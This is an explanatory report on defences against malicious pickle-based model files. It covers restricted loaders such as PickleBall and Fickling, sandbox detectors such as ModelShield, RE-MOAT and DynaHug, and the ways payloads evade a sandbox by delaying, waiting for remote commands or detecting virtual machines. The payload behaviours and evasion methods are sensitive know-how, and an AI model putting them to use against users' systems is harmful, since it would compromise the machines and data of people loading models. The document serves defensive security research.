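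PickleBall analyses the library's code before anyone loads a model, and writes a policy with two lists. One contains the names that a pickle may import, and the other contains the functions that it may call. The paper illustrates the problem with a small library, simplified here:

```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights_to_tensor, (self.filename,))

class Model:
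    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

The analysis keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the model's own class. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and adds the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it permits importing the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. For this library, the analysis takes two steps:

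| Class | What PickleBall finds | Import permitted | Call permitted | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__` method, and one attribute of type `Tensor` | `Model` | None | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | A `__reduce__` method that returns `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | Nothing, since a file name is plain text |

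The finished policy permits two imports and one call. A genuine pickle creates an empty `Model`, calls `read_weights_to_tensor` to get the weights and attaches them to the model. It never names the class `Tensor`, so the policy doesn't list `Tensor` as a permitted import or call. If a pickle also tries to call a function that runs shell commands, PickleBall raises a security error.

Having two lists limits what a pickle can do with an imported class. The pickle can create an empty object from `Model`, but it can't call `Model`, which would run the class's set-up code with arguments from the file.

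Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can put any type of object in an attribute, or add new attributes while it is running. PickleBall's list of allowed imports therefore sometimes omits a name that a harmless model needs. When a model file imports an unlisted name, PickleBall inserts a placeholder instead of stopping immediately, and the placeholder raises an error only if something tries to use it. Loading can then succeed if the missing part was, say, a record of training settings that the model never uses again.

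The policy restricts which functions a pickle can call but not the arguments it passes to them. In the small library, an attacker could still make `read_weights_to_tensor` open a file of their choice. Kellas and colleagues say they know of no attack that bypasses PickleBall by combining permitted functions, but they do not rule one out.

Real policies leave an attacker more functions and imports to use than the example does. For most of the libraries in the study, the policy permitted 61 functions, while the models called two during loading. The policy for YOLOv11, a library for recognising objects in images, permitted 1,816 imports, and the tested models used 63 of them.

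### How many models PickleBall loads

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files. They loaded each harmless model, ran it once and checked that the result was the same as with ordinary pickle. They also loaded the malicious files under every library's policy. PickleBall and `weights_only` blocked all 84, whereas ModelScan missed nine.

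The results for the harmless models were as follows:

| Library | Models tested | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The totals depend heavily on the choice of libraries. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode loaded every model from 12 of them and none from the other four, which save more than plain weights. PickleBall's advantage in this test comes entirely from those four. It loaded almost every model from flair, one of the four. For pickle models in general, the 15.4% of repositories in the larger survey is a better guide to how much `weights_only` rejects than the 37.7% of models here.

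PickleBall's perfect score on malicious files is good evidence that it blocks the attacks published so far. But 82 of the 84 files came from collections that earlier scanners had found, and their payloads called functions that no model library needs. None was an attempt to build a payload from functions that PickleBall permits. Later tests by other researchers used the same dataset, so they have the same limitation.

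Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. PickleBall took between 9 and 30 seconds to analyse a library, and has to repeat the analysis only when the library's code changes. Enforcing the policy added 0.42 milliseconds to a typical load. However, Kellas and colleagues measured this overhead against a version of pickle written in Python, so it may be larger when compared with the faster C version that programs normally use.

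Manual work is a bigger obstacle. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing up to about 100 lines in each, before their analysis tool could process them properly. They suggest that library developers could generate a policy with each release and include it in the library. Until developers do that, users need to know which class a model should have and generate the policy for it themselves.

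### Why harmless models fail

PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models, and Kellas and colleagues traced the causes:

| Cause | Models affected |
|---|---|
| The model uses a different name for a permitted class | 44, all from YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 |
| The model uses an attribute that a program added after creating it | 4, from flair and PyAnnote |
| The model loads a second pickle while running | 2, from MeloTTS |
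| The model uses a class left over from an older version of the library | 1, from PyAnnote |

PickleBall rejects some models because they use a different name for a permitted class. For example, the policy permits YOLOv5's `Conv` class under its full name, `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but some model files use `models.common.Conv`, which isn't on the list. If someone added these alternative names and the models had no other problems, PickleBall would load 245 of the 252. But each alternative needs checking, because a module called `models.common` on the user's machine might belong to another program.

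Attributes added later are harder to deal with because the class definition doesn't mention them and publishers seldom release the training program that added them. The placeholders let twelve flair models load and run even though they contained training records that the policy had missed, because nothing used those records. The one flair model that failed used such a record during loading.

The two MeloTTS models, which generate speech, loaded successfully. When they ran, they opened a second pickle that needed an unlisted function, and PickleBall blocked it. PickleBall checked this pickle because it replaces Python's pickle module. The block was a false alarm, but a second pickle can carry a payload as easily as the first, so a defender would normally want the loader to check it.

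### Fickling's allowlist

Fickling, the decompiler from Trail of Bits, can also work as a restricted loader. A developer adds one line at the start of a Python program, and Fickling then checks every import that a pickle makes and raises an error if one isn't on its allowlist. Like PyTorch's allowlist, Fickling's is the same for every library, but Trail of Bits compiled it from the imports in popular models.

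The company went through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and kept the imports it judged harmless. To qualify, an import must not:

- run code or lead to code running, in any form
- read or change the attributes or items of an object
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory
- load further serialised data, even indirectly

The rule on attributes excludes `getattr`, the function that produces so many false alarms in scanners.

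Trail of Bits tested the list on clean pickles from Hugging Face and on copies with inserted payloads. Fickling stopped all the altered files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The 99% may be slightly too high, because Trail of Bits doesn't say whether it had also used the clean files to write the list. It also isn't comparable with the 15.4% for `weights_only`, which is the share of repositories with at least one rejected file.

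If Fickling rejects a model that a developer considers safe, the developer can add the missing import to the list or switch off the check for part of the program. This is more practical than turning off all protection, but the developer still has to decide what to trust, as with PyTorch's `add_safe_globals()`. The four rules give some basis for that decision.

### What a restricted loader leaves uncovered

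None of these loaders checks the Python and shell scripts in a repository, so they would not have protected someone who ran the fake Privacy Filter's `loader.py`, which didn't need a pickle. PyTorch handles repository code separately, through `torch.hub` functions that can download a repository and run its scripts. These functions used to do so by default with only a warning. Since version 2.11, they ask the user to confirm first unless the repository is on a trusted list, according to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Turning on `weights_only` doesn't replace that confirmation.

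PickleBall derives its policy from the library's source code and assumes that code is trustworthy. If a repository supplies its own model class along with the weights, an attacker may have written the class, and PickleBall would then permit whatever function the class's `__reduce__` method returns. PickleBall covers only pickle, so other formats need their own restrictions, such as Keras's safe mode.

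Digregorio and colleagues point out that PickleBall and Fickling act mainly during loading, so they can't assess what a model does during inference or training. In Ali and Case's first count, almost half of the malicious models acted only when run. A restricted loader can still stop some delayed attacks. If a pickle would replace one of the model's methods with a forbidden function, PickleBall puts a placeholder there instead, and calling the method raises an error. But a payload in code that the loader permits or doesn't check still runs when the program uses the model to make a prediction.

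## How does a sandbox tell a malicious load from a normal one?

A sandbox loads a model file with the real library and records what happens, so it doesn't have to parse the file itself or know which functions are dangerous. The record is hard to interpret because loading a harmless model also opens files, starts threads and sometimes opens a network socket. Somebody has to work out which of these actions came from the model.

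### What the log contains

Most of the sandboxes that researchers have built for models run on Linux. They load the model in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, and use a program such as `strace` to log every system call with its arguments and result. The same call can have an innocent or a harmful purpose:

| System call | What it asks for | Harmless use during loading | Harmful use |
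|---|---|---|---|
| `openat` | Open a file | Read the weights | Read a private login key |
| `socket` | Create an endpoint for communication | Test whether networking works | Prepare to contact an attacker |
| `clone` | Start a thread or a process | Share work among processor cores | Start a hidden program |
| `execve` | Run another program | Look up the name of the operating system | Run a shell |

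According to Ali and Case, one call to `torch.load()` can produce thousands of system calls. Some come from PyTorch, and others from graphics card software, other packages and the dynamic linker, which finds the shared libraries that a program needs. They all reach the operating system from the same process, with nothing to show which part of the program made them. This attribution problem gets worse when a framework (a library such as PyTorch or Keras that builds and runs models) spreads its work over several threads and processes, and reuses the same thread for unrelated tasks.

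Digregorio and colleagues examined a model in the PickleBall collection that was labeled "malicious" but contained no payload. Loading it still opened a socket, which they traced to a networking test in a package that Hugging Face's hub library depends on. Python imported that package partway through loading, so the test appeared in the log as if the model had caused it.

### Searching for a few suspicious calls

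In 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* introduced an early tool of this kind, which later papers call ModelTracer. It records system calls and Python function calls from just before the model loads until just after. It then searches the record for four system calls (`socket`, `connect`, `execve` and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions) and for the Python functions `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. A person reviews the matches.

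ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 models. Fourteen were malicious, including nine that opened a backdoor to an outside server. The other 72 were false positives, only about 0.6% of all the harmless models. But malicious models are so rare that false positives still made up 84% of the flagged models.

All 72 false alarms had the same cause. The process had opened a socket, bound it to the computer's own internal address and closed it immediately, so it had not contacted another machine. This was probably the same networking test that Digregorio and colleagues later traced. Ignoring such sockets would have removed every false alarm in the study, but the researchers concluded more broadly that a detector has to consider a call's purpose as well as its name.

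They also checked a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones that ModelTracer had missed. This is weak evidence, because even if 50 of the unflagged models were malicious, a sample of that size would have about a one in five chance of including none. The short list of calls also doesn't cover some kinds of harm, such as reading or deleting the user's files.

### Learning normal behaviour from call counts

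Another approach is to learn what normal loading looks like and flag anything that differs. Aim Labs, a security research group, announced a scanner in 2025 that compares a model's actions with a baseline. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, describe a similar system called DynaHug and give detailed measurements. DynaHug works like this:

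1. It takes a task, such as text generation, and downloads about 2,000 of the most liked Hugging Face models for that task, leaving out any that the hub's scanners have flagged.
2. It loads each model in a container and counts how often each system call occurs.
3. It turns the counts into a row of numbers for each model, along with a yes or no for whether each call occurred at all.
4. It trains a one-class support vector machine on these rows. This is a classifier that learns from normal examples only, by drawing a boundary around the region where most of them lie.
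5. It classifies a new model as malicious if its row falls outside the boundary.

Training on harmless models alone makes sense when there are millions of them and very few malicious ones. Grouping them by task narrows the range of normal behaviour. The results for the three tasks were as follows:

| Task | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 14 of 2,025 |
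| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 15 of 2,004 |
| Feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs to use) | 18 of 2,017 | 10 of 2,017 |

For text generation, this gives an F1 score of 0.9963. When Nambiar and colleagues gave the classifier only a list of which calls had occurred, without their counts, it missed 339 malicious text-generation models instead of 14. The most useful counts for recognising malicious models were those of `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex`, which programs use to start and coordinate threads and processes. DynaHug may therefore mainly be detecting that a payload has started an extra process.

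The researchers made nearly all the malicious test files by inserting a payload into a harmless model. For each task, 2,000 such files shared only 84 payloads, and the researchers had already used 64 of those payloads to choose the classifier's settings. The other 20 are a better test of how DynaHug handles new payloads. DynaHug caught 986 of the 1,000 text-generation models that contained one of them.

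DynaHug did much worse when Ali and Case tested it on the PickleBall collection, flagging all 336 files, 252 of which were harmless. Ali and Case blame the training data, because they used a classifier trained on text-generation models and the collection covers many tasks and libraries. DynaHug's design calls for a separate classifier for each task, so this was a harsh test. But a company would have to train and maintain all those classifiers, and would depend on publishers to label each model with the right task.

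Ali and Case also tried DynaHug on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face. It could load only nine, because it supports only PyTorch files, and four of those nine acted only during inference, which DynaHug doesn't monitor. It gave every file the same score, including a harmless PyTorch model. The classifier was probably reacting to something all the logs had in common, such as the machine that produced them. Nambiar and colleagues themselves warn that `strace` logs vary with the hardware and software environment. A company that wanted to use DynaHug would probably have to train it on its own machines, and perhaps retrain it after a major upgrade.

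Nambiar and colleagues also reduced the logs to 58 types of system call and gave them to language models. GPT-5.2 flagged only 12 of the 2,025 harmless text-generation models but missed 221 of the malicious ones.

### MOAT: a list of permitted actions

Digregorio and colleagues also rely on normal behaviour being predictable, but they list that behaviour instead of training a classifier. They call the design MOAT and their working version RE-MOAT.

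A familiar problem in malware detection is that an action which is normal for one program may be alarming in another, so no single list of permitted actions would suit all programs. The argument for using such lists with models is that their behavior varies much less, because the framework carries out most of the actions. Two PyTorch models may contain very different weights, but PyTorch reads both in much the same way. One list for each combination of framework and phase (loading or inference, for instance) should therefore cover a very large number of models.

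To write such a list, MOAT first translates system calls into actions, a step that Digregorio and colleagues call action abstraction. This is necessary because a call's name often doesn't reveal what it does:

| System call | Detail in the arguments | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `mmap` | No file attached | Reserve memory |
| `mmap` | A file attached | Access that file |
| `clone` | The thread option is on | Start a thread |
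| `clone` | The thread option is off | Start a process |

An action also includes its target, so reading `model.pt` is a different action from reading `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. Reading `model.pt` is also different from writing to it.

RE-MOAT separates loading from set-up by calling the framework's loading function itself, so it can mark exactly when loading begins and ends. It sends one signal to the process immediately before the call and another immediately after, and records only the system calls in between. Before the first signal, it imports the framework, checks for a graphics card and triggers other set-up work that libraries tend to postpone until they need it. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that they had to add about 20 such steps. Because the networking package is already imported, its test socket opens before recording starts and no longer causes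 a false alarm.

During the recorded phase, RE-MOAT intercepts each system call, translates it into an action and looks it up in the list, which Digregorio and colleagues call the execution boundary. In simplified form, the boundary for loading a PyTorch model is very short:

| Kind of action | What the boundary permits |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Files in the Python installation and the model's own folder |
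| Changing files | PyTorch's temporary files for loading |
| Using devices | Printing to the terminal |
| Changing the process's own state | Everything |
| Asking for system information | The time |
| Using the network | Nothing |
| Starting another process or program | Nothing |

The boundary for loading a Keras model is a little longer. It lets the framework run `uname`, a program that prints the name of the operating system, but only from four exact locations.

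To write the boundaries, Digregorio and colleagues generated 600 harmless models, 100 for each of six combinations of framework and file type, and ran them under RE-MOAT. They then added about 1,000 real models from Hugging Face to exercise parts of the frameworks that the generated models might not use. Whenever a new action appeared, an analyst looked for its cause and considered whether an untrusted model could abuse it. If allowing a whole folder was too risky, the analyst allowed individual files instead.

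This produced five boundaries, covering loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Each has 4 to 21 entries, but many recur, so there are 27 different entries. Checking a new action took 10 minutes to 3 hours. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two working days.

The method depends on the framework doing the loading. Harmless loader scripts in a repository may download files or start a compiler, and the PyTorch boundary would forbid both. MOAT's short lists therefore wouldn't work for these scripts without much more analysis.

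### A test with unfamiliar exploits

Digregorio and colleagues set the boundaries before testing RE-MOAT on 27 exploit samples, and gave it no rules about the flaws those samples used. Twenty-three samples used eight published flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. The other four used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. To recreate the conditions before the published flaws were reported, the researchers installed vulnerable versions of the frameworks or switched off the protections against those flaws.

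RE-MOAT flagged all 27, along with four samples from an earlier study of attacks through TensorFlow's own functions. The samples attempted four kinds of attack: planting code to run later, sending a private file to an attacker, revealing the victim's network address, and adding the attacker's key to allow login. When a flaw was too limited for the full attack, the researchers used the closest version it allowed.

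The result is good evidence that RE-MOAT doesn't need to know how an attack gets in. But all four goals require actions far outside normal model behaviour, such as contacting a server or writing to a folder unrelated to the model. The test is weaker evidence of how well RE-MOAT detects payloads whose effects stay close to what a framework normally does.

RE-MOAT's reports also led the researchers to an unpublished weakness in Keras. While studying harmless Keras models, they noticed that one type of layer loaded a second model from a separate folder, bypassing safe mode. The Keras developers confirmed the problem and said they already knew about it.

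### ModelShield: tagging calls and matching patterns

Ali and Case built ModelShield, the tool behind their survey of 145,000 models. ModelShield adds a label to each system call showing which model operation it belongs to, then looks for harmful sequences. The labelling relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system:

1. ModelShield replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers that do the same work.
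2. When a program calls a wrapper, the wrapper stores an identifier and the current phase in a table in the kernel, under the number of the current thread.
3. At each system call, an eBPF program looks up the thread's number in the table and adds the identifier and phase to the record.
4. If the thread starts another thread or process, an eBPF program copies the label to it.

The fourth step is important because payloads often run in a child process. ModelShield also updates the label whenever Python gives an existing thread a new task, and it records which process started which so that it can trace calls that arrive before their label. If none of this identifies the model, it assigns the call to whichever model it is analysing at the time.

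These labels show that a call happened during `torch.load()`, but not whether the pickle or PyTorch caused it. A package imported for the first time during loading would presumably get the same label as a payload. MOAT avoids much of this confusion by importing packages in advance, while ModelShield relies on its patterns to distinguish imports from payloads.

ModelShield has 195 patterns, in eight classes:

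| Class | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | 83 | Read a login key and send it to a server |
| System manipulation | 34 | Delete system logs |
| Lasting backdoors | 21 | Add a login key for the attacker |
| Remote control | 16 | Give an outside server a command line |
| Running malicious code | 15 | Write a script to disk and start it |
| Gaining extra privileges | 11 | Switch to the administrator's account |
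| Ransomware | 8 | Encrypt one user file after another |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 7 | Start a mining program |

Most patterns are sequences of steps. In one pattern for stolen login keys, the process opens a key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. ModelShield goes through the record once and tracks how far each pattern has progressed. It usually doesn't raise an alarm when a process only reads a sensitive file, because frameworks sometimes do this for harmless reasons.

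Checking only the order of steps would produce false matches. For example, a process might read `/etc/hosts`, a file of network names, to find a server's address and then download weights, without sending any of the file's data. ModelShield therefore also checks that the process reads the same file it opened, sends data through the same socket it connected, and sends an amount consistent with what it read. It allows for growth from encoding, since 3,000 bytes become about 4,000 when converted to Base64, a common way of writing data as text.

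These checks need details that a basic log may lack. For example, a `read` call identifies a file only by a temporary number, so ModelShield keeps track of which path the process opened under that number and adds the path to the record.

The patterns cover only behaviour that somebody has thought of. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one whose pickle ran a small system program, and Ali and Case added a pattern for it, bringing the total to 195. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, and in one case it labelled Python's ordinary search for a module as an attack with high confidence.

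### The reverse shell of March 2026

ModelShield's record of the fake Qwen2 model shows how this works in practice. The file used PyTorch's old TAR format, and its payload, a reverse shell (a command line that the attacker controls from outside), passed through four processes:

| Process | What it did | What ModelShield made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Python) | Opened the model file and read it | Labelled as loading |
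| 1 | Unpacked the archive into a temporary folder | No match |
| 1 | Read system files, including `/etc/passwd` | No match |
| 1 | Read the last 110 bytes of the pickle and started process 2 | Label passed on |
| 2 | Opened standard system libraries and started process 3 | Label passed on |
| 3 | Ran the `bash` shell, asked for system information and started process 4 | Match: running malicious code |
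| 4 | Created a socket and tried to connect to an outside server | Match: remote control |
| 4 | Wrote two short error messages | No match |

The third row shows a standard library reading `/etc/passwd` to look up a user, before the payload had started. The row would worry most people reading the log, since attackers often read that file to find out which accounts exist. A rule that flagged every read of the file would have caught the malicious model, but because of the library's lookup rather than the payload, and it could also have flagged harmless models in the same format.

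The payload started in the fourth row, when the pickle called a function that runs shell commands. All later actions came from other processes, so a tool that monitored only the original Python process would have recorded it starting another process, but not the shell or the connection. ModelShield could link all four because each new process inherited a label from the one before it.

The error messages suggest that the connection failed, perhaps because the server was no longer responding. ModelShield still raised an alert because the attempt to connect was enough to trigger one.

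Ali and Case list this model among the 19 that acted only when run, but their own trace shows that the payload started during loading. ModelShield had assigned the child processes to the later phase. The true number of such models may therefore be a little lower than 19.

### Permitted behaviour or harmful behaviour?

MOAT would probably have flagged the same model earlier, when the first process started the second. Its boundary for PyTorch loading doesn't permit new processes, so it wouldn't have needed to follow them or detect a reverse shell. It might have raised an alarm even earlier, over access to `/etc/passwd`, which isn't in the simplified boundary either. If so, it might also flag harmless models in the old TAR format until an analyst added that file to the boundary.

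A list of permitted actions produces false alarms when a harmless model does something new. A list of harmful patterns misses new kinds of attack, such as the model that GPT-5.5 found. ModelShield had passed that model, although it ran another program, because no pattern covered that program. A boundary like the one for PyTorch loading would have stopped it even if nobody had anticipated the attack.

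ModelShield's list of harmful behaviour is still much harder to evade than a scanner's list of dangerous functions. On Linux, nearly all the Python functions that can run a command end up making the same few system calls, so an attacker who swaps one function for another usually leaves the same trace. Ali and Case's 195 patterns can therefore cover far more payloads than 195 function names could.

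MOAT's boundaries may need changing when a new version of a framework behaves differently, though Digregorio and colleagues used two versions each of PyTorch and Keras without changing any. ModelShield's patterns depend less on the framework because they describe attacks, but the patterns need updating when attackers find new kinds of harm to do. ModelShield supports 17 frameworks, compared with three for RE-MOAT.

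A list of permitted actions is probably the better choice for a company that uses one or two frameworks, because its staff can investigate an occasional false alarm. The company can start with a simple test that imports all the libraries first, loads the model from a local disk, and rejects the model if loading it starts a new process or opens an outside connection. ModelShield's patterns are more useful to a hub that receives thousands of unfamiliar models a day, because its staff can't investigate every unusual action. Both methods miss payloads that do nothing until after the test.

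## Why can a malicious model do nothing while the sandbox is watching?

A sandbox can only report on code that runs. If a payload stays inactive during the test, the log looks like that of a harmless model. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) calls this an inherent limitation of the method, because the analyst sees only the path the program took. When a malicious model does nothing in a sandbox, the cause is usually mundane, such as a missing package. Deliberate evasion seems to be rare so far.

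### Thirty-seven misses

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on the 84 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall collection. It detected 47 of them. They then worked out why it had missed the other 37:

| Cause | Files | What happened in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Missing package | 5 | Loading failed before the payload started |
| Windows payload | 4 | The payload called something that doesn't exist on Linux |
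| Payload unable to run | 4 | Two had programming errors, and two tried to run a script that wasn't there |
| Printed message | 16 | The payload wrote some text to the screen |
| Harmless file | 4 | The payload created a file such as `p0wn3d.txt` |
| Other harmless behaviour | 3 | One compiled code without running it, one opened a debugger and waited for someone to type, and one rebuilt an array |
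| Wrong label | 1 | The file had no payload |

Ali and Case say that none of these 37 cases was a classification failure, because ModelShield never passed a model after recording a harmful pattern. They still count all 37 as misses, which is right from a user's point of view, since the user would have gotten the same clean result for a Windows payload as for a harmless model.

With the missing packages installed, ModelShield detected all five of those files, raising its detection rate from 56% to 62%. Excluding the 28 files that were mislabeled, couldn't run or did nothing harmful would raise the rate to 93%, leaving only the four Windows payloads undetected.

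### Is a file that prints a message malicious?

Kellas and colleagues collected nearly all their malicious files from those that scanners had flagged. A scanner labels a file based on its code, so a pickle that calls `eval` to print a greeting can get the same label as one that steals a login key.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that the greeting shouldn't count as malicious, because printing doesn't affect the system an attacker wants to compromise and `eval` gives the attacker nothing that pickle doesn't already allow. They counted 18 such files, two more than Ali and Case did, and relabelled them as harmless, along with three others that couldn't do any damage when loaded. They report that RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 files (26%) with the original labels and none with the new ones.

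When measuring a sandbox, it makes more sense to leave out files like this one, because they do nothing harmful for it to observe. There is still a case for the original labels when a company is choosing models. The company should reject such a file because it contains a program where only weights belong. That program runs without the user asking for it, and its author could easily replace the greeting with a destructive command.

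The four files that created something like `p0wn3d.txt` are harder to classify. ModelShield has no pattern for writing an unimportant file, so it passed them. RE-MOAT seems to have flagged them, since it missed only the 21 relabelled files, which didn't include these four.

### Missing packages and the wrong operating system

If a pickle refers to a function from a package that isn't installed in the sandbox, the import fails and loading stops. The victim may well have the package, perhaps from following the model card's installation instructions.

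Digregorio and colleagues ran into this problem on a much larger scale. They collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025 and installed only the main frameworks. They excluded 10,815 files, about 12%, because these needed other packages and couldn't run fully. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974 files, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

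If the excluded files were malicious at the same rate, about three of them would be. The real number could be higher or lower, since models that need extra packages aren't a random sample. Digregorio and colleagues recorded these files as untested. A company should do the same with any model that fails to load in the sandbox, rather than record it as having passed.

RE-MOAT and ModelShield run on Linux, so neither can show what a Windows payload does. Digregorio and colleagues removed three files from the PickleBall collection for this reason. The fake Privacy Filter loader did its damage only on Windows. A Linux sandbox that ran it would have recorded a web request for the command, but none of the theft that followed. Analysts of ordinary malware have similar trouble. *MLRan* (2025), a study of ransomware, notes that some samples fail because they are corrupt or need a different operating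 system.

A crash can also end the test early. Ali and Case checked ModelShield against the eight malicious models that static scanners had found among 10,000 on Hugging Face. It detected five. Two of the others crashed the framework before their payloads started, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. Eight models is a very small sample, but the check is useful because it didn't start from ModelShield's own detections.

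### Payloads that start when the model is used

A sandbox that only loads a model will miss a payload that starts when a program uses the model. Ali and Case list 19 of their 41 malicious Hugging Face models as acting only then.

The 19 is best read as an upper limit, because ModelShield can assign a payload's processes to the wrong phase, as it did with the fake Qwen2 model. It may have done the same with another of the 19, a scikit-learn model whose pickle called a system program, which normally happens during loading. Other entries could have the same error, because all 19 belong to the class of attacks that run malicious code, often by starting another process.

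Most of the 19 also look like tests. Seventeen have a word such as "bypass", "rce" (remote code execution), "poc" (proof of concept) or "test" in the model's name, and 16 had no downloads when ModelShield found them. They show that people know how to delay a payload until the model is in use, but they are weak evidence of how often real attackers do it.

A payload could respond only to particular inputs, so running the model once may not trigger it. ModelShield guesses from the configuration file what type of input the model expects, then generates one, such as a random image or a series of tokens. If the configuration file is missing, it uses the framework's defaults or words in the folder's name. A random image is unlikely to trigger a payload that runs only on a specific one. Ali and Case acknowledge this limitation but give no example of such a model from a hub.

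Neither ModelShield nor RE-MOAT monitors training, so both would miss a payload that starts when a company fine-tunes the model.

### Delays, remote commands and unused scripts

A short sandbox run may end before malware's harmful behaviour begins, but a longer one reduces the number of samples an analyst can test in a day, as Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues explain in *Does every second count?* (2021). They found that the amount of code a sample executes tends to level off after about two minutes, according to *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021).

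That result offers only limited reassurance about models. It describes malware in general, and a payload set to start next week would not show up on the curve in either the second minute or the tenth. ModelShield allows up to five minutes for each model, but half of its tests finished within about 12 seconds. In the Privacy Filter attack, HiddenLayer found a pause of up to 60 seconds just before the stealer started.

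A payload may also depend on a command from a remote server. If the server is offline or sends something harmless during the test, the sandbox can't record what the command would have done. The request still appears in the log, and is reason enough to reject a model file. A request from loader code is weaker evidence, because loaders often have to download files.

The sandbox may never run the harmful script. ModelShield and RE-MOAT load a model file with the framework's loading function, as most programs do. A script like the fake Privacy Filter's `loader.py` runs only if somebody types the command from the model card. Nambiar and colleagues assume that a defender will follow the publisher's loading instructions, which would have included running that script, but in their experiments DynaHug loaded only `pytorch_model.bin`.

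Two of ModelShield's 37 misses had a related problem because their pickles tried to run a Python script that wasn't in the model file. A defender can cause the same failure by copying a model file out of its repository and testing it alone. It is safer to put the whole repository in the sandbox and test both a plain load and the publisher's own command.

### Payloads that look for a sandbox

Ordinary malware often checks whether it is being analysed and does nothing harmful if it is. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites measurements in which 40% to 80% of modern malware used at least one technique to evade analysis.

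Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file in the wild that did this, and RE-MOAT has no defences against it. This is consistent with other evidence that many of the malicious models on Hugging Face are simple tests. But such files could still exist, because a model that successfully hid from sandboxes would also be hard for researchers to find.

The stealer in the Privacy Filter attack checked for virtual machines, debuggers and sandboxes, but it was never in a model file and reached the victim several steps after the loader ran. HiddenLayer saw it send stolen data during a sandbox run, so the stealer's checks didn't always work. HiddenLayer reports no such checks in the loader, so a Windows sandbox that ran the loader while the command was online should have recorded the hidden PowerShell process, even if the stealer had then exited.

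Checking for a sandbox can itself leave traces. Nambiar and colleagues built four models with more advanced payloads. One waited before acting, one worked in stages, one disguised its code and one checked for a virtual machine. DynaHug detected all four. It picked up the extra file reads needed for the virtual machine check, while ModelTracer missed that model because file reads aren't on its list of suspicious calls. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because there was only one example of each technique and all four models used the same unusual Python package.

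Whether a malicious model can detect a sandbox also depends on how the sandbox monitors it. ModelShield records system calls from inside the kernel, where Ali and Case say the monitored process can't detect the recording. RE-MOAT uses an older debugging interface that lacks this advantage. Even if the monitor is hidden, the rest of the machine may not look real. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) found that current sandboxes still differ from real computers with AI software, and that a convincing imitation is expensive to maintain.

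Differences between machines can also make a detector trained on sandbox logs less accurate. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), such a detector caught 63.2% of malware in sandboxes but only 16.7% on users' machines. The malware consisted of ordinary programs, so these percentages don't apply to model files, though DynaHug seems to have a similar weakness.

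### What the remedies cost

More environments would prevent many of the ordinary failures. Ali and Case keep five ready-made sets of packages, each built around a framework or a group of related libraries, and choose one for each model. Together the sets support the formats of 99.8% of the models in their survey, although a model in a supported format may still need a package that the set lacks. They considered a separate environment for each model impractical because it would take too much time and storage.

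Digregorio and colleagues suggest detecting missing packages and installing them on demand. The packages would also have to be installed inside the sandbox, since installing an unknown package can run code. Windows payloads need a Windows sandbox with its own monitoring software, because both research tools depend on Linux features.

For a large hub, the main burden is computing time. One copy of ModelShield can test about 4,856 models a day, not counting downloads, so it would need about 450 days to test Hugging Face's 2.2 million models once. Testing every model in all five environments could take up to five times as long. At ModelShield's average speed, a company with 50 models could test them all in all five environments in a little over an hour.

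A company can also choose better inputs than a hub can, because it knows what it wants the model to do. It can run the model in the sandbox on realistic examples, and include a short training run if it plans to fine-tune. Somebody has to prepare these tests, and the examples shouldn't contain confidential data, because a payload may be able to read them. Even good examples can't cover every input that might trigger a payload.

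Repeated tests can catch a payload that waits for a certain date or depends on a remote command that changes. Hubs would have to retest even models with no new commits, which adds the overhead already described. Repeating the same test won't help if the payload needs a package the sandbox lacks, or if it was written for Windows and the sandbox runs another operating system.

Static checks fill several of these gaps because they don't need the payload to run. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, and accept that static scanners will raise more false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that may raise fewer. It follows a pickle's instructions in its own version of the pickle machine without carrying out the dangerous ones, then examines how the pickle uses each function instead of relying on the function's name.

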